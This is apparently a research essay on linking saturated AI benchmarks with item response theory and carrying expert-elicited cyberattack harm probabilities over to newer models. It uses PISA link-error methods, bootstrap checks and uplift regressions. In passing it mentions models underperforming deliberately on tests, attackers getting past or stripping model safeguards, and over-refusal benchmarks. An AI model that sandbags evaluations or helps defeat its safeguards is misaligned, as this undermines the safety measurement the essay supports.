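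OR-Bench-Hard would be even worse, because it gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are between −0.77 and −0.67. If evaluators treated it as another measure of safe behaviour, they would tend to give the strictest models the highest probabilities of harm. Averaging it with the other two benchmarks also cancels much of what the three have in common. Reversing its scores first raised the average correlation among the three from −0.18 to 0.78.

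### Tests and remedies

| Assumption | Test | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability explains results on both benchmarks | Predict hidden answers with one ability and with two; compare actual and predicted scores | Two abilities predict clearly better, or the errors follow a developer or skill | Link only the items that test the shared skill; if too few remain, consult experts again |
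| The link is the same for every group of models | Estimate it separately by reasoning, access and developer, with the same scaffold | The links place a model in different rows, and the gap exceeds what shuffled labels produce | Use the link for the model's own group, or report both results |
| Each item works the same way for every group | Compare success rates among models of equal ability | One group solves an item much more often | Repair or drop the item, or give it a separate difficulty for each group |
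| The new model's answers fit the scale | Calculate a person-fit statistic and compare with earlier versions of the model | The model fails easy items but solves hard ones, or its ability drops unexpectedly | Check for refusals, faults and deliberate underperformance, then retest |
| Items are independent among models of equal ability | Compare Q3 with simulated independent data | Far more pairs than expected exceed the threshold, especially within one environment | Score each environment as one item, or use a testlet model |

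## Estimating how large the linking error is

Even if the two benchmarks measure the same ability, the link between them is an estimate. In the running example, a model that scores 25% on the successor has an ability of 0.90. If the successor has 100 items, the standard error from the model's own result is about 0.23, and evaluators can reduce it by running the model again. But every conversion also uses the successor's estimated difficulty of 2. If the true difficulty is 1.7, the model's ability is 0.60, and repeat runs won't reveal the error. Linking error is the uncertainty that comes from having to estimate the successor's difficulty.

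The estimated difficulty depends on which AI models and anchor items the evaluators used and which statistical model they fitted. They can estimate the effect of each choice by changing it and recalculating the link.

### How PISA reports linking error

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and reuses some questions so that each round's results fit on the earlier scale. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs PISA, publishes a link error for each pair of rounds. According to the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019), the standard error of a change in a country's average score is

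SE of change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the country's average in the two rounds. For reading in 2015 and 2018, the link error was 3.93 points. If a country's average has a standard error of 2.5 points in each round, the standard error of the change is 3.5 points without the link error and 5.3 with it. The average then has to move by about 10 points, not 7, to be statistically significant.

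A country that tested every 15-year-old would remove almost all of SE₁ and SE₂, but it would still need a change of nearly 8 points. Testing more students averages out the luck of who took part, but it doesn't reduce the link error, because a mistake in the link moves all of a country's scores together. The same limit applies to the 2025 round, which tested more than 760,000 students, according to the OECD.

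The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) explains how to estimate the link error. Analysts take the answers from an earlier round and calculate each country's average twice, once with the original calibration and once with a newer one. With a perfect link, the two averages would agree. The squared link error is the average squared disagreement over G countries:

link error² = (1/G) × Σ (average under old calibration − average under new calibration)²

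In practice, the OECD replaces this with a calculation based on medians, so that a few unusual countries don't dominate. Including more countries makes the estimate more reliable but not smaller, because it measures how far a typical country moves. Evaluators could do the same with AI models instead of countries, by comparing older models' abilities before and after adding the successor benchmark to the scale.

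PISA leaves out the link error when it compares boys with girls in the same round, because a shift in the scale affects both groups equally. Likewise, evaluators can rank two models that both took the successor benchmark without a link, but they need one to place either model among the rows of the harm table.

PISA's link error is a poor template for benchmarks for two reasons. First, the OECD treats it as equal across the whole scale, but if the slope of a benchmark link is wrong, the resulting error grows with distance from the overlap window. Evaluators should therefore report the error at several scores. Second, PISA changed its method in 2015. Robitzsch and Lüdtke point out in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA* that the older figure described uncertainty from the choice of questions, while the current one reflects other uncertainties. A benchmark link needs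 an estimate of both.

### Resampling the models

Each shared model gives a separate estimate of the successor's difficulty. Assuming a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 0.5 on the old scale that scores 20% on the successor implies a difficulty of 0.5 + 1.39 = 1.89. The invented results below are for six models from three developers, each run many times so that chance has little effect on its score.

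| Developer | Difficulty implied by first model | Difficulty implied by second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| C | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The average is 2. Evaluators can use the bootstrap to see how much it depends on these six models. They draw six models at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculate the average, and do this several hundred times. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 such resamples to estimate the uncertainty of item parameters.

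Bootstrapping over single models gives a standard error of 0.11. Resampling whole developers is better, because models from the same developer resemble each other, and it gives 0.14. Both figures are too low, because the bootstrap understates the error when there are few units to resample. The usual formula for the standard error of an average corrects for this and gives 0.12 for single models and 0.17 for developers. Even 0.17 is rough, since it comes from only three developers.

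Bulut found similar problems with coding agents. In simulations with 15 models and six scaffolds, Bulut predicted the abilities of untested combinations. The 95% intervals contained the true ability only 82–92% of the time, partly because six scaffolds were too few to show how much scaffolds vary. In the real data, with ten models and ten scaffolds, differences between models accounted for an estimated 81% of the variation in ability, with a bootstrap interval of 54% to 93%.

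The standard error of 0.17 applies to the average difficulty. The successor may also be easier or harder for a new model than that model's ability would predict, as it was for the six shared models, whose implied difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.29. Adding more shared models would shrink the standard error but not this standard deviation. PISA's formula measures the same kind of spread, with countries in place of models. This spread matters more than the standard error to anyone judging a single new model.

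### Resampling the anchors

If the link uses anchor items, evaluators can leave out one at a time and recompute the link. When all four anchors P, Q, R and S are sound, the successor's difficulty comes out as 2 whichever one they drop. If S has leaked, the mean/sigma method gives very different results depending on which anchor they drop.

| Anchor left out | Estimated difficulty of the successor |
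|---|---|
| None | 3.66 |
| P | 3.89 |
| Q | 3.72 |
| R | 6.51 |
| S | 2.00 |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would have no reason to doubt it. The other rows show that the link depends heavily on single items, but not which item is at fault.

With a longer list of anchors, evaluators can bootstrap again, drawing items instead of models. They should draw dependent tasks, such as those from one environment, together. If the converted difficulties of 20 independent anchors scatter around their old values with a standard deviation of 0.36, the standard error of the average shift is 0.36/√20, or 0.08. School surveys have far more anchors. According to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, the eighth-grade mathematics tests of TIMSS, another international survey, shared 126 items between 2007 and 2011. With the same scatter, the error from 20 anchors is about two and a half times the error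 from 126.

Evaluators need to resample both models and anchors. An unlucky choice of anchors can shift the link for all the models, so the difficulty estimates from different models may agree closely and still be wrong.

### These tasks, or tasks like these

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its success rate over the wider population of similar questions. The best estimates of the two may be equal, but the margin of error is usually larger for generalized accuracy because it accounts for the choice of questions.

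A model that always solves the same 20 of the old benchmark's 40 items has an accuracy of exactly 50% on those 40 items. As an estimate of the model's accuracy on similar items, that 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points, which equals 0.21 units of ability in the middle of the old benchmark. Reducing this error requires new items, because the model would solve the same 20 if it were run again.

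NIST analyzed 22 language models and found that this consistency varies between tasks. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, their answers were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore lean towards using more questions for the table problems and more repeat runs for the logic problems. NIST also found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

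A harm table needs generalized accuracy, because no attacker will face the 40 benchmark tasks and the experts assumed those tasks were evidence of what a model could do elsewhere. The link relies on the same assumption, since a score on the successor is evidence about performance on the old benchmark only if both contain examples of the same wider kind of task. Benchmark accuracy is enough only for checking what a model scores on the old tasks.

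NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which treat item difficulties as draws from a distribution and estimate that distribution along with the AI models' abilities. These mixed models give narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages do, but require more assumptions. Both methods' margins depend on the items being a fair sample. Benchmark developers often choose tasks because they are available or easy to mark, and statistical formulas can't correct the resulting bias.

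### Changing the statistical model

Evaluators can estimate the third part of the error by refitting the link with other reasonable methods. For the shared models K, L and M, replacing logits with probits barely changes the conversion inside the overlap window but changes it more above the window.

| Score on the successor | Matching old score, using logits | Matching old score, using probits |
|---|---|---|
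| 25% | 79% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 97% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

In the last row, the curves give expected failure rates on the old benchmark that differ by a factor of about ten, and no shared model scored high enough to show which curve is right. Other alternatives include a different anchor method and a statistical model in which every item has the same slope. Published margins often leave out this part of the error. For example, Epoch AI's intervals for its capabilities index are calculated on the assumption that the S-shaped curve is correct.

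The estimation software matters too. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that IRT programs were designed for human testing, where thousands of people answer a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks often have few models and thousands of items, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three IRT models, and compared four estimation tools (marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network) across 18,000 conditions.

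Classical methods can become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that scale can give unreliable model rankings and estimates of item properties when there are few models or when abilities don't follow a bell curve. Both problems affect linking, because the conversion is calculated from item properties and the harm table depends on the order of models and rows. Saturation makes it likely that abilities will form clusters instead of a bell curve, since evaluators may have one group of old, weak models and another of new, strong ones.

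The two collections that Habba and colleagues used show that the minimum number of models varies from case to case. Jiang and colleagues, as cited by Bulut, warn that 30 models are too few to recover item properties well. However, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates. Those 12 were chosen to cover the whole range of ability, and the analysis used their success rates on each item. Stable estimates can still be biased, so this result doesn't settle how many models are needed.

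Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that evaluators can run on their own data, and Bulut used a version of it:

1. Fit the IRT model to the real answers.
2. Treat the estimated abilities and difficulties as if they were true, and simulate new answers for the same number of models and items.
3. Fit the IRT model to the simulated answers.
4. Compare the new estimates with the values used in the simulation, and repeat many times.

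In Bulut's simulations, the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Because the difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, this still leaves a typical error of about 0.4 for a single task. An average over many anchors would be much more precise. The simulations can't reveal whether the fitted curve has the wrong shape, because they generate answers from that curve.

### Adding the errors together

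If the three parts of the linking error are independent, their squares add. With 0.17 from resampling developers, 0.08 from resampling anchors and, say, 0.06 from changing the method, the total is √(0.17² + 0.08² + 0.06²), or about 0.2. Varying all three at once is safer. In each of perhaps a thousand rounds, a program resamples developers and anchors, picks one of the acceptable methods, refits the link and converts the new model's score. The spread of the results then includes any interaction between the sources of error. If two methods disagree widely, evaluators should report both results.

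For the model that scores 25%, the linking error of 0.2 is the smallest part of the uncertainty. The uncertainty in its own result contributes 0.23, and the tendency of single models to depart from the link contributes 0.29. Together they give a standard error of about 0.42, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.7. The harm table's middle row is at 0 and its top row is at 0.92, so the model could be just above the middle row or well above the top one.

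### Chains of successors

Benchmarks now saturate so quickly that a harm table may soon be several links away from the newest benchmark. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, the standard error after four links is 0.2 × √4, or 0.4. The 95% interval from linking error alone is then ±0.78, which is most of the distance between two rows of the table.

Bias in the same direction at every link adds up faster than random error. If every link makes the next benchmark look 0.1 too hard, four links overstate a model's ability by 0.4, as much as the total random error. This is realistic, because noise in low scores tends to inflate a new benchmark's estimated difficulty, and that noise would recur with each successor. Errors in steepness multiply, so four links that each stretch the scale by 10% stretch it by 46% in total.

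Neighbouring links also share a benchmark, so their errors may not be independent. When PISA calculates trends over several rounds, it simulates the link errors jointly to account for this. Evaluators can do the same by resampling the whole chain at once.

Direct links avoid some of the accumulation. PISA compares each earlier round with the 2018 scale directly, and its link errors for reading don't grow steadily with time.

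| Reading, compared with 2018 | Link error in points |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.04 |
| 2003 | 7.77 |
| 2006 | 5.24 |
| 2009 | 3.52 |
| 2012 | 3.74 |
| 2015 | 3.93 |

Evaluators can rarely link a long-saturated benchmark directly to the newest one. But they can refit the whole chain of links whenever new results arrive, and they can run each model on every benchmark where its score is informative, not only on neighbouring ones.

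### Why item-level results have to be public

An outside researcher who has only overall scores can resample the models but cannot resample the anchors, find a leaked item, compare item slopes or test whether tasks depend on one another. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish the items, the test conditions, the models' responses and the score for each response alongside the totals. Every benchmark run already produces these data, but developers routinely discard them once they have the total.

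One of the paper's examples is close to a failed link. It compares the MMLU scores of 66 models from before November 2023 with the scores of 72 models from after June 2024 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The newer models scored higher, even though their test was harder. We can't tell from the total scores whether the models had improved, the test had become too easy or its questions had leaked.

To show that publication is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each dataset includes between 11 and 252 models, so even in this archive some have too few for a reliable link.

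Publishing totals and item results together also exposes plain mistakes. Bulut compared the two for public runs of SWE-bench Verified and found two broken item files. One run reported a score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. Anyone who used that file in a link would have treated a strong model as having no ability.

The main objection to publishing items is that they can leak into training data. For a benchmark of dangerous skills, the tasks and the models' solutions might also help an attacker. Developers can avoid much of this risk by publishing only a table of whether each model got each task right, with each task labeled by a code and its environment. That is enough to resample the anchors and refit the link. Checking the answer keys would still require access to the tasks, which a developer could give to a few trusted auditors.

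## Carrying the harm probabilities across

A link places a new model on the old benchmark's ability scale, and the harm table gives the experts' probabilities at a few points on that scale. Combining the two takes little arithmetic, but nobody seems to have published a case of using a psychometric link to carry a harm probability from one benchmark to another. Murray and colleagues come closest. They tie each step of an attack to a single benchmark, and they list as future work a statistical model that would merge several benchmarks into one measure of capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who raised benchmark saturation as a concern, but it doesn't propose a way to link benchmarks.

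The procedure therefore joins parts that researchers have so far used separately:

1. Convert each row of the harm table into an ability, using the old benchmark's curve.
2. Convert the new model's score on the successor into an ability on the same scale, using the link.
3. Find the rows on either side of that ability and interpolate between their probabilities.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with values drawn from the uncertainty in each input, and report the spread of results.

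### Turning the rows into abilities

In the running example, the rows are benchmark scores, and the curve converts them to abilities of −0.92, 0 and 0.92. Real harm tables are harder to convert because the experts usually saw tasks instead of scores. Murray and colleagues told their experts that the "hardest task" a model can solve is one it solves more than nine times out of ten. The model also solves the easier tasks, and it mostly fails the harder ones.

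There may be no ability in the IRT model that fits this description. Take anchors Q and R from the running example, with difficulties of 0 and 1 and a slope of 1.5. To solve Q 90% of the time, a model needs an ability of ln(9)/1.5, or 1.46. But a model of that ability also solves R 67% of the time, whereas the description requires it to fail R more often than not. The analyst therefore has to relax one of the two requirements. If "can solve Q" means solving it half the time, the row belongs at ability 0. If it means 90% of the time, the row belongs at 1.46, which is more than one and a half rows higher.

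It is simpler to turn each task into a score first. The later human panel considered five Cybench tasks that rank 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th of 42 by first solve time. A model that solves every task up to and including one of these scores 7%, 26%, 57%, 81% or 90% respectively, and the benchmark's curve converts those scores to abilities. The analyst should then estimate the new model's ability from its overall score too. *Position* (2025) points out that IRT can give two models with the same accuracy different abilities if they fail items with different slopes. Using overall scores for the table's rows but item-level answers for the new model could therefore shift the model relative to those rows.

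Researchers now use rougher rules. On BountyBench's detection tasks, the best system that Murray and colleagues knew of had solved five of 47, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. They treated the system as able to solve the easiest 14 tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. If they had counted the solved tasks instead, they would have credited it with only the easiest five. An IRT fit would replace both rules with an estimate based on how hard each task is for AI models, and would show how uncertain that estimate is.

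### A score inside the table

A model that scores 25% on the successor has an ability of 0.90, between the 20% row at 0 and the 35% row at 0.92. A straight line between these rows in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), is

log-odds of success = −1.386 + 0.830 × θ

At 0.90 this gives 34.6%. Interpolating linearly in percentages gives the same result, so the choice of rule hardly matters when the ability is this close to a table row.

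The uncertainty in the ability matters more. The link in the example has a standard error of 0.2, so its 95% interval extends about 0.4 in either direction.

| Ability | Probability, continuing the log-odds line above the top row | Probability, staying flat above the top row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 35% |
| 1.30 | 42% | 35% |

With all the sources of error included, the 95% interval for the ability is about 0.1 to 1.7, which gives probabilities from 21% to 51% on the log-odds line. The upper end of this range is an extrapolation, because the table's top row is at an ability of 0.92 and the experts gave no probabilities above it. The best estimate is inside the table, but nearly half of the interval lies above the top row.

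To include every source of error, a program repeats these steps thousands of times. It picks one of the resampled links, draws a plausible true score for the model, and converts that score to an ability. It adds a random deviation to represent how far individual models fall from the link. Then it picks one expert, draws a plausible set of probabilities from that expert's stated ranges, and reads off the probability at the simulated ability.

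Murray and colleagues have already built most of what this requires. Their attack models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of quantities whose probabilities depend on one another, and the benchmark result is one of those quantities. In their published results they set it to a single row of the table, but an analyst could instead spread probability over several rows to represent the link's uncertainty. In each random draw, they also take all the estimates for an attack from one expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts within a draw would hide that.

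For the same reason, each simulated attack needs a single ability value for all its steps. Suppose both steps of a two-step attack follow the example's harm table. The chance of completing both is 8% at ability 0.50, 12% at 0.90 and 18% at 1.30. With four such steps, the chance at 1.30 is nearly six times the chance at 0.50. If the program drew a new ability for each step, the errors would partly cancel and the result would look too certain. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection.

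### A score above the top row

A model that scores 50% on the successor has an ability of 2. It would score 95% on the old benchmark, but the table stops at 80%. Three simple rules for continuing the table match every row but give different values above 80%.

| Rule above the top row | 50% on the successor (ability 2) | 80% (ability 3.39) | 95% (ability 4.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 35% | 35% | 35% |
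| Straight line in probability | 52% | 75% | over 100% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 57% | 81% | 94% |

Testing the model again or adding more shared models to the link would give a better estimate of the ability but would not narrow this gap. The link can't supply the harm probability at that ability; only the experts can, and nobody asked them for it.

The flat rule gives only a lower bound. The straight line in probability eventually passes 100%, which is impossible. The log-odds line stays below 100% but approaches it as ability rises. That is wrong if some targets are out of reach for any attacker, for instance because they have offline backups that make encrypting their files pointless. If half of the targets are like that, the probability can't exceed 50%. A log-odds line rescaled to that ceiling gives 45% at ability 2 instead of 57%.

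The experts' estimates are another reason not to use one rule for every step of an attack. When Murray and colleagues asked about ransomware, estimates for gaining access to the victim's network stayed flat over the easier tasks, jumped, and then stayed flat again. Estimates for encrypting the victim's files stayed flat at first and then rose sharply, with some experts giving nearly 100% for the hardest tasks. Estimates for running code on the victim's machines rose more smoothly. An extrapolation from the last two rows would be badly wrong if the curve was about to jump or had just finished jumping.

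There is little outside evidence on how the probability of harm rises with ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that cyberattack success scales log-linearly with model capability, but describes AI's help with biological weapons as uneven and different at each stage. If "log-linearly" means a straight line in the logarithm of the probability, applying that rule to the example's table gives 67% at ability 2, which is higher than under any of the three rules. The result passes 100% at ability 2.66, so a log-linear rule could describe only part of the range.

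Disagreement between experts widens the range further. Suppose the top row's 35% is the average of two equally large groups, one estimating 50% and the other 20%, and that both estimated 20% in the middle row. Extending each group's log-odds line to ability 2 gives 83% and 20%, which average 52%. Extending the line through the averages gives 57%. The analyst should therefore extrapolate for each expert separately and publish the spread. In the ransomware study, the human experts' estimates of total risk also became more uncertain as the hypothetical model became more capable, so the top of the table is the least reliable basis for extrapolation.

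For the model that scores 50%, an evaluator can defend the statement "at least 35%, if the table still applies". A single figure such as 57% would depend mostly on the analyst's choice of rule. The table doesn't give regulators a useful upper bound, because it doesn't exclude a probability close to 100%.

### The sufficiency assumption

Even for a model inside the table, the transfer depends on the sufficiency assumption, that harm depends on benchmark results only through the ability they measure. In symbols,

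P(H | X, Z, θ, C) = P(H | θ, C)

Here H is the harm, X is the model's results on the old benchmark, Z is its results on the successor, and θ is the model's ability. C is the circumstances: who the attacker is, what they attack, how well defended the target is, and what access the attacker has to the model. If the assumption holds, someone who knows the ability and the circumstances learns nothing more about the harm from which tasks the model solved.

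The simulation then calculates the probability for a new model by averaging the experts' values of P(H | θ, C) over all the abilities that fit its results on the successor benchmark, using weights from the link. The transfer also requires C to be the same when the probability is used as when the experts answered, or to differ only in known ways.

Statistical checks can provide evidence against the sufficiency assumption but can't confirm it. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three abilities to describe eight safety benchmarks, which was a reason not to carry probabilities between all of them. But even a perfect fit to one ability would show only that the benchmarks' results are consistent with each other. The data don't include harm, so the checks couldn't detect a skill that matters greatly to an attacker but that neither benchmark tests.

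### Did the experts judge tasks or abilities?

The experts judged hypothetical models that could solve particular tasks, and they never saw the number 0.92. If an expert gave a high probability because one task resembled the attack, that judgment depended on the task rather than on general ability. The expert might have given a lower probability for a model that reached the same ability by solving other tasks.

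The best reply to this objection is that Murray and colleagues encouraged the experts to infer what broader capabilities a model would have if it could solve every task up to the given one, and not to focus on the specific skills that task required. An expert who answers this way is making something close to a judgement about the model's ability.

The experts did not always manage it. When discussing network access, they noted that a task involving the web server software Gunicorn was closer to the attack than some harder tasks, and so might indicate more help to the attacker. Many of them found it hard to generalise from technical tasks to extracting a ransom. One argument was that earlier AI models tended to be good at everything, so a good coder was also a good negotiator, while newer training methods can produce models that are very strong in technical fields without being much better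 at writing. If so, a later model with the same technical ability may lack the broader capabilities that an expert inferred from a task in 2025.

Evaluators can test this by giving experts two sets of tasks with the same difficulty but different content and asking for the probability of the same harm for each set. If the answers agree, the experts are responding to ability. If they don't, the table needs separate rows for the different skills, or a narrower benchmark that tests only what the step requires.

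Murray and colleagues tried something similar with a language model in place of the experts. They took AI models that had real results on both Cybench and BountyBench, and had the language model estimate from each benchmark how much those AI models would help an attacker. The two estimates for a given model were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This is encouraging, because the sufficiency assumption predicts such agreement for two benchmarks of the same skill. But the estimates would also agree if the language model gave similar answers regardless of the information it was given, and human experts may be less consistent. In the ransomware study, human estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. There are several possible explanations, including that the two benchmarks informed different parts of the attack and that the BountyBench tasks may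 have covered a wider range of difficulty.

### Skills that only the successor requires

A successor benchmark can be harder because it requires an ability that the old one doesn't. Suppose the old benchmark consists of short puzzles, while the successor's tasks take many hours of work without human help. Two models might solve puzzles equally well, but only one can work alone for days. That model would be much more useful to an attacker. It might not raise the chance of success at any single step, but it could let the attacker run many more attacks at once. A table of success probabilities would not show this increase in the number of attempts.

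The tests for a second ability can often detect such a skill, and the analyst can then link only the items that don't depend on it. The skill also need not invalidate the whole table, because the attack models estimate the number of attempts separately and experts could revise only that figure.

This reply works only if some of the tested models have the skill and others lack it. If every new model gained the skill in the same year that its puzzle-solving improved, the data would look like a single ability rising. The carried probability would then be too low for all the new models, because the original experts had imagined models that solve puzzles well but lack this skill. A statistical test would not reveal the problem, so someone has to read the successor's tasks and work out what they require besides the skill the old benchmark tested.

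### Circumstances that have changed

The experts gave their probabilities on a particular date, for particular attackers, defences and access. Months or years may pass before anyone uses them for a model measured on the successor benchmark. In that time companies fix weaknesses, criminals change their methods, and developers strengthen or lose control of their safeguards. According to Murray and colleagues, the ransomware group Cl0p was once known for stealing and encrypting its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. For such a group, the old probability that the encryption step succeeds is no longer much use for estimating the harm.

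A link can't correct for any of this, because it only concerns the models. The same problem also affects a harm table whose benchmark hasn't saturated. The remedy is to update the circumstances separately from the ability.

Sometimes a single new judgement is enough to update every row. Suppose experts agree that new defences have halved the attacker's odds at every level of ability. The model with ability 0.90 then gives the attacker a 21% chance instead of 35%. If the defenders also use AI, the change in odds may differ between levels of ability, and the experts would then need to give more than one number.

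Access can be a separate factor too. Instead of assuming full access to the model, Murray and colleagues suggest, later versions of their attack models could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. When the table gives an attacker's total chance of success, the analyst also has to add the chance without the model:

P(success) = q × P(success with the model) + (1 − q) × P(success without it)

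If q, the probability of getting access, is 60% and the attacker has a 5% chance without the model, the 35% becomes 23%. This adjustment doesn't apply to a model whose files anyone can download, because attackers can remove its safeguards.

To make such updates, evaluators need to know what the experts assumed. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions and evidence behind each parameter. The workshop's participants generally thought that changes in the evidence, and not only a fixed schedule, should prompt an update. Such changes include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, or the failure of a core assumption. The move to a successor benchmark is a natural time to review the recorded assumptions. If several have failed at once, adjusting the old table may take more guesswork than making a new one.

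### Checking the link with a few new judgements

Making a new harm table is slow, but checking a carried one may take only three or four questions. In the example, useful scores on the successor would be 12%, 25% and 50%. The link predicts 20% for the first, 35% for the second and only "at least 35%" for the third.

The same experts should also answer a question about the old benchmark. A score of 80% on the old benchmark and a score of 25% on its successor indicate almost the same ability, so the two answers should match. If the answers differ from each other or from the old table, the pattern of differences suggests why.

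| Panel's answer for 80% on the old benchmark | Panel's answer for 25% on the successor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | The old probability still holds at this ability |
| 50% | 50% | The link holds, but circumstances have changed or this panel is more pessimistic |
| 35% | 50% | The link is wrong, or the successor requires a skill that matters for harm |

An evaluator needs the question about the old benchmark to tell the last two cases apart. In the second case, the evaluator can raise the other rows too, preferably after checking one of them. In the third, the evaluator should stop using the link until someone has found the cause.

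Small panels give imprecise answers. In the top row of the Cybench pilot, the five estimates ranged from 38% to 75%, and their average has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The averages of two different panels of that size would often differ by 10 points by chance. Asking the same people both questions removes much of this noise, since a pessimist will tend to be pessimistic about both.

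The experts should not see the carried probability before they answer. Murray and colleagues worry that showing reviewers a finished model pulls their estimates towards it. Some experts in the pilot also felt that seeing the tasks in order pushed their estimates up, so asking the old and new questions on different days is safer. The questions should describe actual tasks as well as percentages.

The question about a score of 50% checks the link and also adds a row at ability 2. Suppose the panel answers 45%. A model of ability 1.30 then lies between two rows, and interpolation in log-odds gives it a harm probability of 38% instead of the extrapolated 42%. A single question about a high successor score can therefore be more useful than several that confirm the middle of the table. Evaluators could add one such row with each new benchmark, while the models of interest still score well below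 its ceiling.

Language models could further reduce the effort these checks take. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies them as substitutes for expert panels in structured risk estimation, including the estimates that turn scores on benchmarks such as Cybench and CyberGym into risks. A simulated panel could answer hundreds of questions about both benchmarks and show where the carried values look most doubtful, so that human experts can concentrate on those. Human experts should still make the final judgment. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to rely on language models to judge the danger of systems built in the same way. In the ransomware study, human experts also became steadily less certain as the hypothetical model grew more capable, but the simulated experts did not. The simulated experts may therefore be overconfident at the top of the table, where new models will usually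 fall.

### Measuring the help that attackers get

Another approach replaces the experts' judgements with measurements. In an uplift study, people attempt a harmful task or a safe stand-in for it, some with an AI model and some without. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes fitting a regression that predicts uplift, the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, from several benchmark scores:

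U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is that score's regression weight. Evaluators could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and reserve human trials for spot checks and for predictions that cross a danger threshold.

This avoids the question of what the experts had in mind, but there is little data to fit. The paper lists nine public evaluations, and only five report an uplift ratio. The only evaluation on cybersecurity is not among those five. One of the five tested people on reconstructing a virus, and the ratio was 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5. Uplift rose across the three models, but three points are too few to show which of several benchmarks predicts it.

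Saturation also affects the regression. When a new benchmark replaces one of those in the regression, it has no weight, because the old trials didn't include it. Linking could help by replacing the separate scores with a single measure of ability. Trials with older models would then inform predictions for newer ones, though predictions for models stronger than any in the trials would still be extrapolations.

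### Asking about harm directly

Some researchers would skip the benchmark. In an online discussion of the nine cyberattack models that used Cybench and BountyBench, a critic asked why experts should estimate one step of an attack for a model known only by its hardest solved task. The critic suggested that they instead estimate the yearly damage from a real model, using everything known about it. The critic did not think benchmark scores were much help in judging the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, for example.

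The critic's second argument was that the multiplication leaves out how attackers, companies and governments would react. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. Defenders can also use the same AI models to find and fix their own weaknesses. An expert who estimates total damage can account for all this, while a product of separate estimates includes only the factors the modellers chose.

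The modellers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. They also cited older studies, from a standard textbook on elicitation, in which breaking a question into parts led to better estimates, though they weren't sure those results apply to this kind of model. Their main argument was that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it does little to help defenders decide which step to block.

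The critic was not persuaded by the point about agreement. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, the critic argued, they disagree about how the parts fit together, and the model does not show this disagreement because it uses the organisers' answer. The modellers answered that experts may disagree about a total because they are imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help to rule this out. Both explanations are plausible. To tell them apart, someone would have to collect narrow and broad estimates from the same people and ask them to explain any difference.

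The modellers said that relying on just two cybersecurity benchmarks was probably the main limitation of their approach, and that some experts had found the task they were given irrelevant to the step they had to estimate. They were working on adding other evidence, such as tests on realistic simulated networks, transcripts of AI models at work and records of real incidents. They also acknowledged that their own models are static and don't show how attackers and defenders react to each other.

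A linked probability has both weaknesses. The link uses the second benchmark only to find a model's place in a table based on the first, so the probability still misses anything about the attack that the old tasks failed to capture. The link also can't use other evidence unless it can be scored like a benchmark. An expert judging a real model can study a transcript of it breaking into a simulated company network, but the link can use only the pass or fail result.

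Direct estimates also have a drawback, because each applies to only one model on one date. Several important models are released every few months, so the same small group of experts would have to start again each time, and their answers could drift without anyone noticing. A linked table gives every model a figure on the same basis, which makes it more useful for comparing models and deciding which need a closer look.

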